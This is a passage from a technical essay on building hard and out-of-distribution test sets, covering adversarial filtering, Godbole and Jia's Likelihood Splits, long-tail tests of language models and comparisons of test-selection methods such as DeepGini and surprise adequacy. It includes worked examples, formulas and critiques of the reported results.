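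Removing the items that one model gets right puts that model at a disadvantage against others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this on 18 pretrained language models, using a version of AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly trains simple classifiers on part of the data and discards the items they predict most easily. Filtering made the sets harder, but scores dropped disproportionately for models that shared their pretrained network with the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was strong. The filter also tended to keep items whose labels human annotators disagreed on.

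The images in ImageNet-A, however, fool other classifiers, older and newer, as well as the ResNet-50 used to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, almost the same as DenseNet-121. Accuracy in the ResNet family rises with depth, from 1.15% with 18 layers to 1.87% with 34, 2.17% with 50, 4.72% with 101 and 6.05% with 152, without the dip at 50 layers that a penalty specific to ResNet-50 would cause. Hendrycks and colleagues note that errors do not always transfer between models. In earlier work on text, the errors of the language model BERT did not reliably carry over even to the weaker GPT-1.

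ImageNet-A may also penalize the whole ResNet family more mildly, which is harder to rule out. Res2Net-50, which changes the internal blocks of ResNet-50, scores 14.59%, and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, scores about 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the better architectures. Part of the gap could instead come from how much each model differs from ResNet-50, the filter, since models that work differently make different mistakes. That difference isn't enough on its own to produce a high score, because AlexNet also differs from ResNet-50 and scores 1.77%. Building a second set with DeiT as the filter and comparing the rankings would settle the question.

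Humanity's Last Exam used models from three companies to filter its questions, so any penalty for being a filter model is spread across those companies. Grok 2, from a fourth company, scored 3.0%, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1, which was also not a filter model, scored 8.5%, and o1, which was, scored 7.8%. There is little sign that the filter models were at a disadvantage, but scores this low and this close together would hardly reveal one.

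The other half of the objection is that such a set covers only a narrow group of weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues found a fair variety of weaknesses in ImageNet-A. Classifiers relied on colour and texture, applied a class too broadly (labelling bicycles and even circles as tricycles), or relied on the background, associating snow with shovels. They also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the set and tested it on the remaining 20%, and it still scored below 2%. If the photographs shared a few simple quirks, that training should have helped. But about 6,000 photographs is a small training set, so the result is only moderately strong evidence of variety.

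Agreement between models also fails to screen out items with wrong recorded answers. Any model that solves such an item correctly is marked wrong, whatever its design, so these failures recur across models just as failures from real difficulty do. On ImageNet-A, the 90% human accuracy shows that wrong labels can explain only a small part of the failures. HLE has no comparable figure, and the audits found many disputed answers. A selection rule that ignores the recorded answer, such as choosing the sentences to which a language model assigns the lowest probability, does not favour wrong labels in this way.

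## Likelihood Splits: holding out the sentences a language model finds least likely

A developer can also choose test items by how unusual their wording is, without checking whether a model answers them correctly. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, re-split existing datasets this way. They use a language model to compute the probability of every input, put the least probable inputs in the test set, and train on the rest. This Likelihood Split requires no new annotation.

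They argue that a language-processing system must handle rare sentences after training mostly on common ones, because no training set can contain every rare sentence. Annotators also tend to produce too many ordinary sentences, so a random test set contains few rare ones.

### From scores to a split

Likelihood Splits scores each input by its log-likelihood under GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, so a low score means unusual text. The developer chooses a fraction p, and the p·|D| lowest-scoring examples in the collection D become the evaluation set. Godbole and Jia divide this set at random into a development set, for tuning, and a test set. The developer can therefore tune on some of the unlikely examples, although the model being evaluated never trains on any of them.

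They split three collections:

- SPIDER has 8,034 English questions, each with a program in the database language SQL that answers it. About 26% go into the evaluation set.
- SNLI has 569,018 sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About 3.5% go into the evaluation set.
- BoolQ has 12,697 yes/no questions, each about a passage. About 40% go into the evaluation set.

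A sentence that is ordinary on its own can be unlikely after a particular text. For SNLI and BoolQ, GPT-2 therefore scores only the second text, based on how likely it is given the first. For SNLI, GPT-2 is also given the correct label before scoring.

GPT-2 can score the examples in two ways. The frozen version is GPT-2 as released, with a short instruction such as "write a database question:" in front of the text. The fine-tuned version is trained further on the collection, so its scores reflect what is unusual for that collection rather than for web text in general. Because a language model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on, Godbole and Jia score each example with a copy of GPT-2 that wasn't trained on it. They divide the collection into three folds, train a copy on two of them, and use it to score the third, repeating this until every fold is scored. The number of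 folds matters little, since 80% of SPIDER's evaluation examples stay the same with five folds.

Two more rules prevent failures unrelated to rare language. For SNLI and BoolQ, the researchers split the examples of each label separately, so that "yes" and "no" answers, for instance, keep their proportions. For SPIDER, they swap examples until every program element in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set, so that the model doesn't have to produce an element it has never seen. For example, if the only question that needs SQL's averaging function lands in the evaluation set, they move it back to training and replace it with another question. As a result, SPIDER's evaluation set does not consist strictly of the lowest-scoring questions.

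### Ten questions, with and without the length control

Log-likelihood makes long sentences look unusual even when they are ordinary. To control for this, Godbole and Jia group the examples by length and hold out the lowest-scoring fraction p of each group.

The table shows ten database questions and their scores, all invented. Five of the questions have five words and five have ten. Since p is 0.4, four questions go into the evaluation set.

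| Question | Score | Score per word | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many singers are there? | −14 | −2.8 | train | train |
| List all the student names. | −17 | −3.4 | train | train |
| Which airlines fly to Boston? | −23 | −4.6 | train | train |
| How many zithers need restringing? | −33 | −6.6 | train | **test** |
| Which luthiers repair baroque theorbos? | −36 | −7.2 | train | **test** |
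| What are the names of all students in each class? | −31 | −3.1 | train | train |
| What is the average age of the singers from France? | −39 | −3.9 | **test** | train |
| How many flights leave from Boston on the first Monday? | −41 | −4.1 | **test** | train |
| Which students are enrolled in more than two different courses? | −44 | −4.4 | **test** | **test** |
| Which apiarists sold more heather honey than clover honey yesterday? | −71 | −7.1 | **test** | **test** |

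Without the control, all four test questions are long, and three of them are ordinary. A model that fails on them may simply have trouble with long questions, since it trained on only one long question. With the control, the questions about zithers and theorbos replace two of the ordinary ones. The question about student enrolment stays in the test set because each group must contribute two questions, and only one of the long ones is unusual.

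Godbole and Jia considered a simpler correction, dividing each score by the number of words as perplexity does, but found that it overcorrected and moved short examples into the evaluation set. This is probably because the first words of a sentence are hard to predict, and a short sentence has few later words to bring the average down. In the table, this correction would select the questions about theorbos, honey, zithers and airlines, three of which are short.

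### Results on SPIDER, SNLI and BoolQ

The table shows the percent accuracy of two pretrained language models, T5-base and ELECTRA-large, which Godbole and Jia trained separately on each split. The reversed split, explained below, uses the fine-tuned scores without length control.

| Split | SPIDER, T5-base | SNLI, ELECTRA-large | SNLI, people | BoolQ, ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 85.5 |
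| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuned, length control | 71.3 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| Frozen GPT-2 | 60.6 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Frozen, length control | 73.5 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 81.9 |
| Reversed | 83.9 | 96.7 | | 85.8 |

On SPIDER, T5-base loses 12.6 points on the split from the fine-tuned GPT-2, but only 7.3 with the length control. With the frozen GPT-2, the length control cuts the loss from 18.0 points to 5.1. Most of the frozen split's difficulty therefore comes from long questions, and a developer can test for that without a language model. When Godbole and Jia held out the longest questions, T5-base scored 50.0%, lower than on any of the Likelihood Splits. On SNLI and BoolQ, the length control makes the splits slightly harder, so length does not explain the losses there.

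ELECTRA-large loses only 2.9 points on BoolQ, and Godbole and Jia warn that the method may not make every dataset much harder. The loss may be small partly because the evaluation set is the least likely 40% of BoolQ, which must include many ordinary questions. The least likely 3.5% of SNLI, by comparison, should be fairly unusual. Holding out a smaller share of BoolQ would test this explanation.

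GPT-2 is at little disadvantage on the splits it helped to create, unlike the filter models in some adversarially filtered sets. When Godbole and Jia trained GPT-2 medium, the size used for scoring, to write SQL, it trailed T5-base by 9.3 points on the random split and 8.8 on the fine-tuned split, though the gap widened to 11.4 points with the length control. Replacing GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 large as the scorer changed 16% of the fine-tuned evaluation set and lowered T5-base's accuracy by another 4.2 points. Different scorers therefore produce similar splits, but accuracies on them are not interchangeable.

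### The reversed split and the causes of difficulty

Any systematic difference between training and test data might lower accuracy, so Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on the unlikely examples and testing on the likely ones. Accuracy was higher than on the random split for T5-base on SPIDER and ELECTRA-large on SNLI, and about the same for ELECTRA-large on BoolQ. They conclude that Likelihood Splits are difficult specifically because models must generalise to rare examples.

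The experiment rules out the idea that any shift in likelihood hurts accuracy. It is weaker evidence that rarity causes the drop, because likely examples may be easier no matter what the model trained on. For example, "How many singers are there?" needs a simpler program than the question about honey. A cleaner test would keep the unlikely test examples but train on a random sample of the remaining data and other unlikely examples. If accuracy stayed low, the test examples would be difficult in themselves, whereas a recovery would mean the model had lacked practice with rare language.

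Godbole and Jia come close to this in their analysis of SPIDER, whose creators supply a tool that grades each program from easy to extra hard. In the development set of the frozen split, 25.4% of the programs are extra hard, compared with 16.4% in the random one. They took T5-base's accuracy for each grade on the random split and computed what it would score with the harder mix:

$$0.077(92.3) + 0.435(82.3) + 0.233(78.4) + 0.254(62.9) \approx 77.2$$

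The actual accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 80.6% on the random development set. The harder mix therefore explains only about 3.5 of the 15.8 points lost. Programs that combine known elements in new ways explain 4.7 points by a similar calculation, but the two effects overlap, so they can't be added. Length probably accounts for much of the rest, given how much the length control reduces the loss on the test set. Godbole and Jia acknowledge they can't fully explain why the splits are harder.

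The evaluation sets contain a larger share of rare words than the training data, and the length control raises this share further. Rare words here are those that occur at most once per million words in ordinary English. The programs differ much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the program elements in the training and development sets is 0.083 for the fine-tuned split, compared with 0.077 for a random split and 0.296 for a split that other researchers designed to separate program structures as far as possible. T5-base scores almost the same on that last split (66.2%) as on the fine-tuned Likelihood Split (66.0%), even though the shifts are very different. A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far a split differs from its training data.

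Godbole and Jia describe their method as a way to create OOD splits, but they also say that none of the examples are truly OOD, because all of them come from the same data collection. Like the silent film review in the earlier example, they are rare but not unfamiliar. Because the training and test data share a source, a model is more likely to learn what the test requires, but this isn't guaranteed. Some SNLI errors involve crowd-surfing or Lincoln Logs, a construction toy, and a model can't work out what those are from sentences about other things.

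### Wrong labels and the place for human review

On the Likelihood Split of SNLI, human accuracy falls by at most 5.1 points, from 88.7% to 83.6%. Godbole and Jia estimate this drop from the roughly 10% of examples that already had labels from five annotators. ELECTRA-large loses 8.4 points on the same split, going from above human accuracy to below it. When earlier researchers applied adversarial filtering to SNLI, human accuracy fell more, from 88% to 78%.

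People lose 5.1 points, which is still large relative to the model's loss of 8.4. If ambiguous pairs and wrong labels lower the model's score as much as they lower people's, only 3.3 points remain as evidence that the model has trouble with rare language. The length-controlled version gives stronger evidence, because people lose 4.3 points on it and ELECTRA-large loses 9.4, a difference of 5.1.

Scoring SNLI with GPT-2 may itself put mislabelled examples in the test set. The scores for SPIDER and BoolQ don't depend on the recorded answer, but for SNLI, GPT-2 scores the second sentence given the label. Suppose the first sentence is "A man plays guitar on stage", the second is "The man is asleep", and an annotator has marked the second as following from the first. Given that label, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a sentence like "A man plays music", so the actual sentence gets a low score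 and is more likely to end up in the test set. Human accuracy is lower on the split made with the fine-tuned GPT-2 than on the one made with the frozen model. This fits the explanation, since the model learns during fine-tuning which sentences go with which label. Scoring the same pairs without their labels would show how large the effect is.

Godbole and Jia looked at errors that another model, RoBERTa-large, made on SNLI and found that a small fraction came from ambiguous or incorrect labels. In one pair, technicians work underground, and the second sentence adds that dinosaurs attacked. The label is "neutral", but the model answered "contradiction", which many people would consider reasonable. Some spelling mistakes also change the meaning, as in "There is a crown outdoors", where the writer evidently meant "crowd". The method tends to select sentences with such mistakes because they are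 improbable text.

The method includes no human review and relies on the existing labels. Review would fit best after the sentences are selected and before they are divided into development and test sets, so that both sets benefit. Reviewers would correct labels and remove sentences whose typing errors change the answer, but they should keep valid sentences that merely look strange, since the split is meant to test those. They would also have to review a random split in the same way, or the comparison would be between a cleaned test set and an uncleaned one. At half a minute per pair, SNLI's 20,000 evaluation pairs would take one reviewer about 167 hours, so a developer might begin with a sample to estimate the error rate.

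### Rare inputs for newer language models

Re-splitting a collection works when the developer controls the training. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) re-splits a collection of Wikipedia articles and holds out those with the most word sequences that occur only once. Researchers who test a large language model have to find or write rare items instead, because the model has already finished its main training.

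*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) adopts Godbole and Jia's definition of a rare statement as one to which a language model assigns low likelihood. It starts from 417 logical rules, written with some help from a language model. A model then fills in the variables one at a time, with a procedure favouring the least likely values. A typical item is the statement that an organisation with a branch in Chile's Tarapacá Region has an office in South America. The common version uses the Great Lakes Region and North America. Asking GPT-4 for less frequent terms did not work, because the resulting statements were on average no less likely than its ordinary ones.

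Three crowd workers judged each of 4,000 statements, and the majority verdict became the label. GPT-4 answered all thirteen phrasings of the question correctly for 23.6% of the common statements and 18.7% of the rare ones. People scored 83.1% and 82.4%, but they could use search engines, so their scores show that people could find answers to the rare items, not that they know rare facts better than GPT-4 does.

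*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) measured rarity directly by counting words in the training data. It tested 16 small models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. A larger model wrote correct sentences with rare words, and the researchers swapped those words between sentences to produce errors such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A small model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Average accuracy on word meaning fell from the most common words to the rarest by 31.9 points for models trained on the smaller corpus and 29.1 points for those trained on the larger one. Accuracy on grammatical agreement, as in "the strategist analyzes", fell by only 12.6 and 7.9 points, and showed no clear relation to word frequency with the larger corpus. No people checked the items. The larger model removed any it could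 not solve, which may have excluded valid but difficult ones.

Neither test fully separates rare wording from difficult content. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) come closer by asking the same question in common and in rare words. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 1,319 school mathematics problems and kept the 738 where all three annotators agreed that the meaning had not changed. They measured rarity by average word frequency, without a language model. The table gives accuracy in percent on these problems and on a similar set of commonsense questions.

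| Model | Mathematics, rare words | Mathematics, common words | Commonsense, rare words | Commonsense, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 77.0 |

Rare wording lowers scores by about 8 points in mathematics and about 2 in commonsense questions. Because the required answer stays the same, this is better evidence that wording affects performance than a Likelihood Split can give. However, the rare versions of the mathematics problems are also about two school grades harder to read on a standard formula, so unfamiliar words may not be the only cause. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved a problem in rare words, it also solved the version in common words. This is surprising, since language models often give different answers to slightly different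 prompts, and the result needs independent replication.

Language models make more errors when the correct answer is improbable, as well as when the question is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The model decoded 92% correctly when the answer was a highly probable sentence, and 47% when it was a very improbable one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 51% and 13% for GPT-4. Training for reasoning raised both figures, but the gap between them remained.

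Whether models appear to do worse on rare material can depend on how researchers score the answers. *TailNLG* (2026) describes a test in which models turn structured facts about common or little-known subjects into sentences. The models scored higher on common subjects with a metric that compares meaning, but with metrics that count shared words, they scored higher on little-known subjects wherever the difference was significant.

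The overall pattern has persisted in models up to about 2024. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude from earlier research that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average. These results don't show how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026. Easy test items could also hide the effect. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview sorted words about equally well into alphabetical order and the less common reverse order. When every word began with "i", which makes sorting harder, it did substantially better at alphabetical order.

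## Choosing a small, varied test set: fifteen selection methods compared

Godbole and Jia rearranged examples that already had labels. A developer who starts from an unlabelled pool has to pay for each label, which is expensive when only a specialist knows the answer, as in medical diagnosis, or when several annotators check each other's work. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe correct answers for such tests as costly and laborious to collect. Often the developer can afford only a few hundred labels for a pool of many thousands of inputs, and has to choose which inputs to label.

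The labelled inputs can serve different aims:

- Finding failures. The set should contain many of the model's errors, preferably with different causes.
- Estimating accuracy. The model's accuracy on the set should be close to its accuracy on the whole pool.
- Retraining. The model should improve as much as possible after it trains on the set.

These aims conflict. A set full of errors makes the model look much worse than it is, and inputs the model has trained on can no longer test it.

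### Uncertainty, surprise and variety

DeepGini, a method from 2020, picks the inputs on which the model is least certain. It squares the probability of each class and subtracts the sum from one:

$$\text{Gini}(x) = 1 - \sum_k p(y = k \mid x)^2$$

If the model divides its probability equally between two classes, the DeepGini score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If it gives one class 97% and another 3%, the score is about 0.06. The softmax score depends only on the top class, so it is 0.5 both for probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% and for 50%, 25% and 25%. The DeepGini scores for these two cases are 0.5 and 0.625. Neither method uses the training data, and both miss photographs like those in ImageNet-O.

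*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) compares each input with the training data instead. When a network processes an input x, each neuron takes a numerical value. The list of these values is the input's activation trace, α(x). Surprise adequacy measures how much the trace of a new input differs from the traces of the training inputs.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. For a classifier, it uses only T_c, the training inputs that the model assigns to the same class as x:

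$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$$

K is a bell-shaped function with its peak at zero and a width set by H, so training inputs with similar traces add a lot to the density and distant ones add almost nothing. The score is 2.3 for a density of 0.1 and 6.9 for a density of 0.001. To reduce computation, Kim and colleagues use a single layer of the network and drop neurons whose values hardly vary.

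Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides one distance by another. Let x_a be the nearest training input that the model assigns to the same class as x, and x_b the training input nearest to x_a that the model assigns to any other class:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

Suppose the model labels a photograph "cat" and the nearest training cat is 3 units away. If that cat is 6 units from the nearest training dog, the DSA score is 3/6 = 0.5. If the dog is only 2 units from that cat, the score is 3/2 = 1.5. A high score can therefore mean either that the input is unfamiliar, because it is far from the training data, or that it is difficult, because it lies near the border between two classes.

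Kim and colleagues measure how much of the range of surprise a test set covers, rather than recommending only the inputs with the highest scores. They divide the range from zero to an upper limit into equal segments and calculate the share of segments that the set occupies. With a limit of 2 and four segments, inputs that score 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 occupy two segments, for a coverage of 0.5. The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and it also excludes inputs that don't belong to the task, such as a traffic sign for an animal classifier.

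Other methods look at the set as a whole. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, use geometric diversity, which is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the chosen inputs. If each row of V is the feature vector of one input in the set S, the score is

$$G(S) = \det(V V^\top)$$

For vectors of length one, each entry of the matrix is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. With two inputs at an angle θ,

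$$G = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

Two identical inputs score 1 − 1 = 0. Vectors 60 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.5, so they score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and vectors at right angles score 1. The score is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two vectors, and for larger sets it is a squared volume.

A single pair of near-copies can bring the whole set's score close to zero. If two vectors are 10 degrees apart and a third is at right angles to both, the score is only 0.03, even though the third input is as different from them as possible. An exact duplicate makes the score zero, so the developer has to remove duplicates first. A set with more inputs than features also scores zero, however varied it is, because that many vectors can't all be linearly independent.

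Aghababaeyan and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 rather than scaling each vector to length one, so some vectors are longer than others. Doubling the length of one vector quadruples the score, so an image with many strong features can raise the score without making the set more varied. The features come from VGG-16, an image network separate from the model under test, so the method needs neither that model nor its training data. Because it uses neither, it can't show whether any of the inputs are OOD. A developer who wants an OOD test set has to combine the method with an OOD score.

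Distribution-aware test selection (DAT), from 2022, uses an OOD detector to divide the pool into ID and OOD inputs. It then picks the ID inputs with the highest DeepGini scores and picks OOD inputs at random. One reason to separate them, given in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021), is that an error on an OOD input may come from a defect in the model or may occur because the input is irrelevant to the model's task. Picking OOD inputs at random also avoids relying on the model's probabilities for inputs unlike its training data. But the result depends on the detector, because DAT treats an OOD input misclassified as ID like any other ID candidate.

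### Near-copies among the highest scores

An OOD score rates each input separately, so similar inputs get similar scores. Suppose a pool of 10,000 street photographs contains 300 taken through a cracked lens, 100 taken in fog and 100 taken at night. The cracked-lens photographs score between 8 and 9, the foggy ones between 6 and 7, the night ones between 5 and 6, and the rest lower. A developer who labels the 200 highest-scoring photographs will have only cracked-lens images, so the test set will have the highest possible OOD scores but cover only one kind of unfamiliar input.

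A better procedure is to keep the top 500, which include all three kinds, and choose a varied 200 from those. ImageNet-A's cap on each confusion had a similar purpose, but applying it required knowing the model's mistakes, while geometric diversity works without labels.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* contains a real case of this crowding. The researchers selected the IMDb film reviews with the highest DSA scores, grouped the model's errors by their features, and treated each group as one fault. For one small classifier, DSA's selections contained an average of 123 errors in 2 groups, whereas random selections of the same size contained 21 errors in 4 groups.

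The grouping has some support. When the researchers retrained models on part of one group, accuracy rose by 67 to 87 points on the rest of that group and by only 16 to 32 points on other groups. Part of the contrast between DSA and random selection could still be an artefact of the grouping algorithm, which may merge neighbouring groups when many errors connect them. The problem also depends on the data, since on Android apps DSA's errors usually fell into more groups than those of any other method.

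### Results in thirty settings

The comparison covers fifteen methods, one of which is random selection, on four collections. MNIST has handwritten digits, Udacity has road images with steering angles, AndroZoo has Android apps that are either malicious or harmless, and IMDb has favourable and unfavourable film reviews. There are 13 models and five kinds of shift:

- corrupted inputs, such as blurred images
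- adversarial inputs, altered to make models fail
- apps from later years
- similar data from another collection
- changed proportions of the labels

In the shifted pools, half of the inputs are OOD. Each method chose sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs.

The study's 1,640 scenarios combine selection methods and set sizes with only 30 settings, each a model paired with a pool. Many scenarios share the same data, so they provide narrower evidence than 1,640 independent scenarios would.

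The table shows averages over the 22 classification settings and four set sizes. It leaves out the eight steering settings because several methods do not apply to them. The last column is the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy on the chosen set and accuracy on the whole pool.

| Method | Preference | Groups of errors found | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 2.7 | 1.97 |
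| Standard deviation | Set with widely spread features | 2.6 | 2.16 |
| Geometric diversity | Set with a large determinant | 2.7 | 2.19 |
| DAT | Uncertain ID inputs, random OOD inputs | 4.3 | 6.55 |
| LSA | Inputs in thinly populated regions | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| DeepGini | Uncertain inputs | 6.9 | 35.87 |
| DSA | Distant inputs and inputs near class borders | 10.2 | 73.07 |

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* concludes that methods which encourage diversity estimate accuracy best, and recommends them for this purpose. This conclusion depends on counting random selection as one of them. Random selection had the lowest error, but it has no rule that makes a set varied. The two methods that do select for variety came second and third. They did much better than most of the methods designed to estimate accuracy, but the results in the table are no reason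 to prefer them to a random sample.

Geometric diversity and standard deviation probably do well because they ignore the tested model's answers and so have no strong tendency to select its errors. For the film-review classifier above, geometric diversity picked 21.0 errors on average and random selection 21.25. A random sample has the further advantage that its likely error is known in advance. If the true accuracy is 86%, about the average for these 22 settings, the standard error with 100 inputs is

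$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{100}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Some evidence favours variety in larger test sets. In one film-review setting with 500 to 1,000 inputs, the error was 0.44 points for geometric diversity, 0.68 for standard deviation and 1.29 for random selection. A single setting can't establish a general advantage, but the result would be worth repeating on other data.

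DAT ranked sixth of the fifteen methods at estimating accuracy, LSA eighth and DSA last. DSA estimates accuracy poorly because it selects so many inputs that the model gets wrong. It found more errors than any other method in 21 of the 22 settings, with an average of 105 errors in 125 inputs, or 84%. The average error rate in the pools was about 14%.

DSA also had the highest average number of error groups, but the group counts may be unreliable. In one Android setting, the published table lists 0.25 errors and 4.25 error groups for random selection, and there can't be more groups than errors. Two film-review settings also have identical counts for all fifteen methods. The large gap between DSA and random selection is probably real despite these problems, but small differences between methods may not be.

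Surprisingly, selecting for geometric diversity found no more groups of errors than random selection. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had recommended the measure because they found that image sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more distinct faults. Both results could be correct if the association is real but too weak to help much with 50 to 200 inputs. Alternatively, variety in a separate network's features may have little to do with what causes a particular model's errors, at least outside images.

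The ranking changes again for retraining. Accuracy on the rest of the pool rose by 4.31 points on average after retraining with geometric diversity's selections and by 4.01 with DAT's. The best classification result, 4.37 points, came from a method designed to activate neurons at many different levels. With DSA's selections, accuracy fell by 0.28 points on average, and by 27.9 points on a pool with Android apps from 2019, where the model had misclassified every input DSA selected. For Android apps, the researchers found that models usually did better after retraining on the selected inputs alone, and a model retrained only on inputs it had misclassified may well become less accurate on ordinary apps.

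The models are small by the standards of 2026. One digit classifier has 7,206 parameters, and the largest model, for steering, has about 19 million. The pools are also artificial, and half of their inputs are OOD, which makes them easier to search than a pool where 1% are. None of the five shifts is semantic, so the results may not hold for pools with inputs from unknown classes. The poor accuracy estimates from DSA and DeepGini should carry over to larger models, because they result from selecting inputs that the model gets wrong, but the exact ranking of the other methods may not.

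### Selection for prompts and a combined score

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) tested selecting inputs for variety on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for changing inputs. The method chooses one input at a time. It measures each candidate's distance to the nearest input already chosen and adds the candidate with the largest distance.

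The result depended on the distance measure. The most successful one compresses two texts together, since similar texts take up little more space than one does alone. Each ordering of the tests gets a score from 0 to 100, which is higher when failures appear earlier and about 50 for random order. The compression distance raised the score by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points. Distances based on short overlapping sequences and on sentence meaning brought no statistically significant improvement.

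The average combines very different results across tasks. On a task about following directions, the compression distance scored 82.6, compared with 48.3 for random order. On a task with logical deductions about three objects, it scored 35.6, compared with 49.9 for random order. It did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Yoon and colleagues suggest that some tasks depend on the form of the text and others on its meaning, but they have no method for choosing the right distance in advance, so a developer would have to label a small sample to find out.

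Yoon and colleagues found that slightly less variety could help. A second version of the method measures distance only from inputs on which the model succeeded, so it can select new inputs close to earlier failures. This raised the score in 32 of the 46 tasks, by about 1% on average. The extra failures may resemble earlier ones, which they consider useful because a developer can learn from a repeated mistake what to change in the prompt. The repetition would be a disadvantage in a test set meant to cover many kinds of input.

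Another approach is to combine two reasons for expecting an error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, score an input as ambiguous if another class is almost as likely as the predicted one, and as atypical if it has few neighbours among the training inputs of the predicted class. Both scores use an estimate of how densely class c surrounds the input's feature vector z:

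$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d \, r_c(z)^d}$$

Here η is a fixed share of each class, r_c(z) is the distance from z within which that share of class c lies, d is the number of features, and V_d is a constant. If η is 1% and a class has 5,000 training inputs, r_c(z) is the distance from z to the 50th nearest of them. Using the same share for every class keeps a large class from looking denser just because it has more examples.

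Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs labels two photographs "cat". The first has a density of 0.40 for cats and 0.35 for dogs, so it is typical but ambiguous, with a 47% chance (0.35/0.75) of being a dog. The second has a density of 0.001 for cats and 0.00001 for dogs. It has a 99% chance of being a cat, but it is atypical, since its density for cats is 400 times lower than the first photograph's. A selection method would have to score both ambiguity and atypicality to find both photographs.

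Li and colleagues compared their combined score with 23 other methods on image and text data. By their account, it came first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four. The aim was to rank misclassified inputs early, so the results don't show whether the errors have different causes. The score also rates each input separately, so near-copies end up next to each other in the ranking. A developer who wants a varied set would still need a second step.

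### Equal quotas for 200 biomedical abstracts

When the important kinds of input are known, a developer can give each one a quota. *Relation Extraction in Underexplored Biomedical Domains* (Delmas, Wysocka and Freitas, 2023) did this for a test in which a model reads a scientific abstract and lists which organisms produce which chemicals. The test's source, the LOTUS database, has over 533,000 organism-chemical pairs from more than 88,000 articles. About 80% of the pairs concern the biological kingdom that includes plants, so a random sample would provide little evidence about the other kingdoms.

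Delmas and colleagues divided the articles by kingdom and ranked those in each kingdom separately. At each step they added the article that brought the sample closest to the greatest possible variety of organisms and chemicals. They measured variety by entropy, here for organisms:

$$H = -\sum_i P(o_i) \log P(o_i)$$

P(o_i) is the share of the sample's pairs that involve organism i. Four pairs have an entropy of 0 if they all involve the same organism, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two, and 1.39 if each involves a different one. Entropy increases with both the number of organisms and how evenly the pairs are spread among them, so well-studied species do not dominate.

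They took the top 50 articles from each of four kingdoms, 200 in all, and an expert annotated every abstract by hand. This was necessary because the database often disagreed with the text. By a rough estimate, only a third of the recorded pairs had both names in the abstract, since some names differed from the database's standard form and some findings appeared only in the full article. With only one expert, they could not measure agreement between annotators.

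The set is a good example of balance, but not of OOD selection, because Delmas and colleagues did not score articles by their distance from any model's training data. Quotas also need a category that someone has already recorded, such as an organism's kingdom. Nobody has labeled an ordinary collection of web photographs with every property that might confuse a classifier.

Balancing a test set changes what its average score means. Suppose a model finds 60% of the pairs for the dominant kingdom and 40% for each of the other three. With equal quotas for the four kingdoms, its average is 45%. If 80% of the literature concerns the dominant kingdom, its average over the literature is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to know what share of pairs the model will find across the whole database needs the 56% figure.

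### Accuracy from a set chosen to find failures

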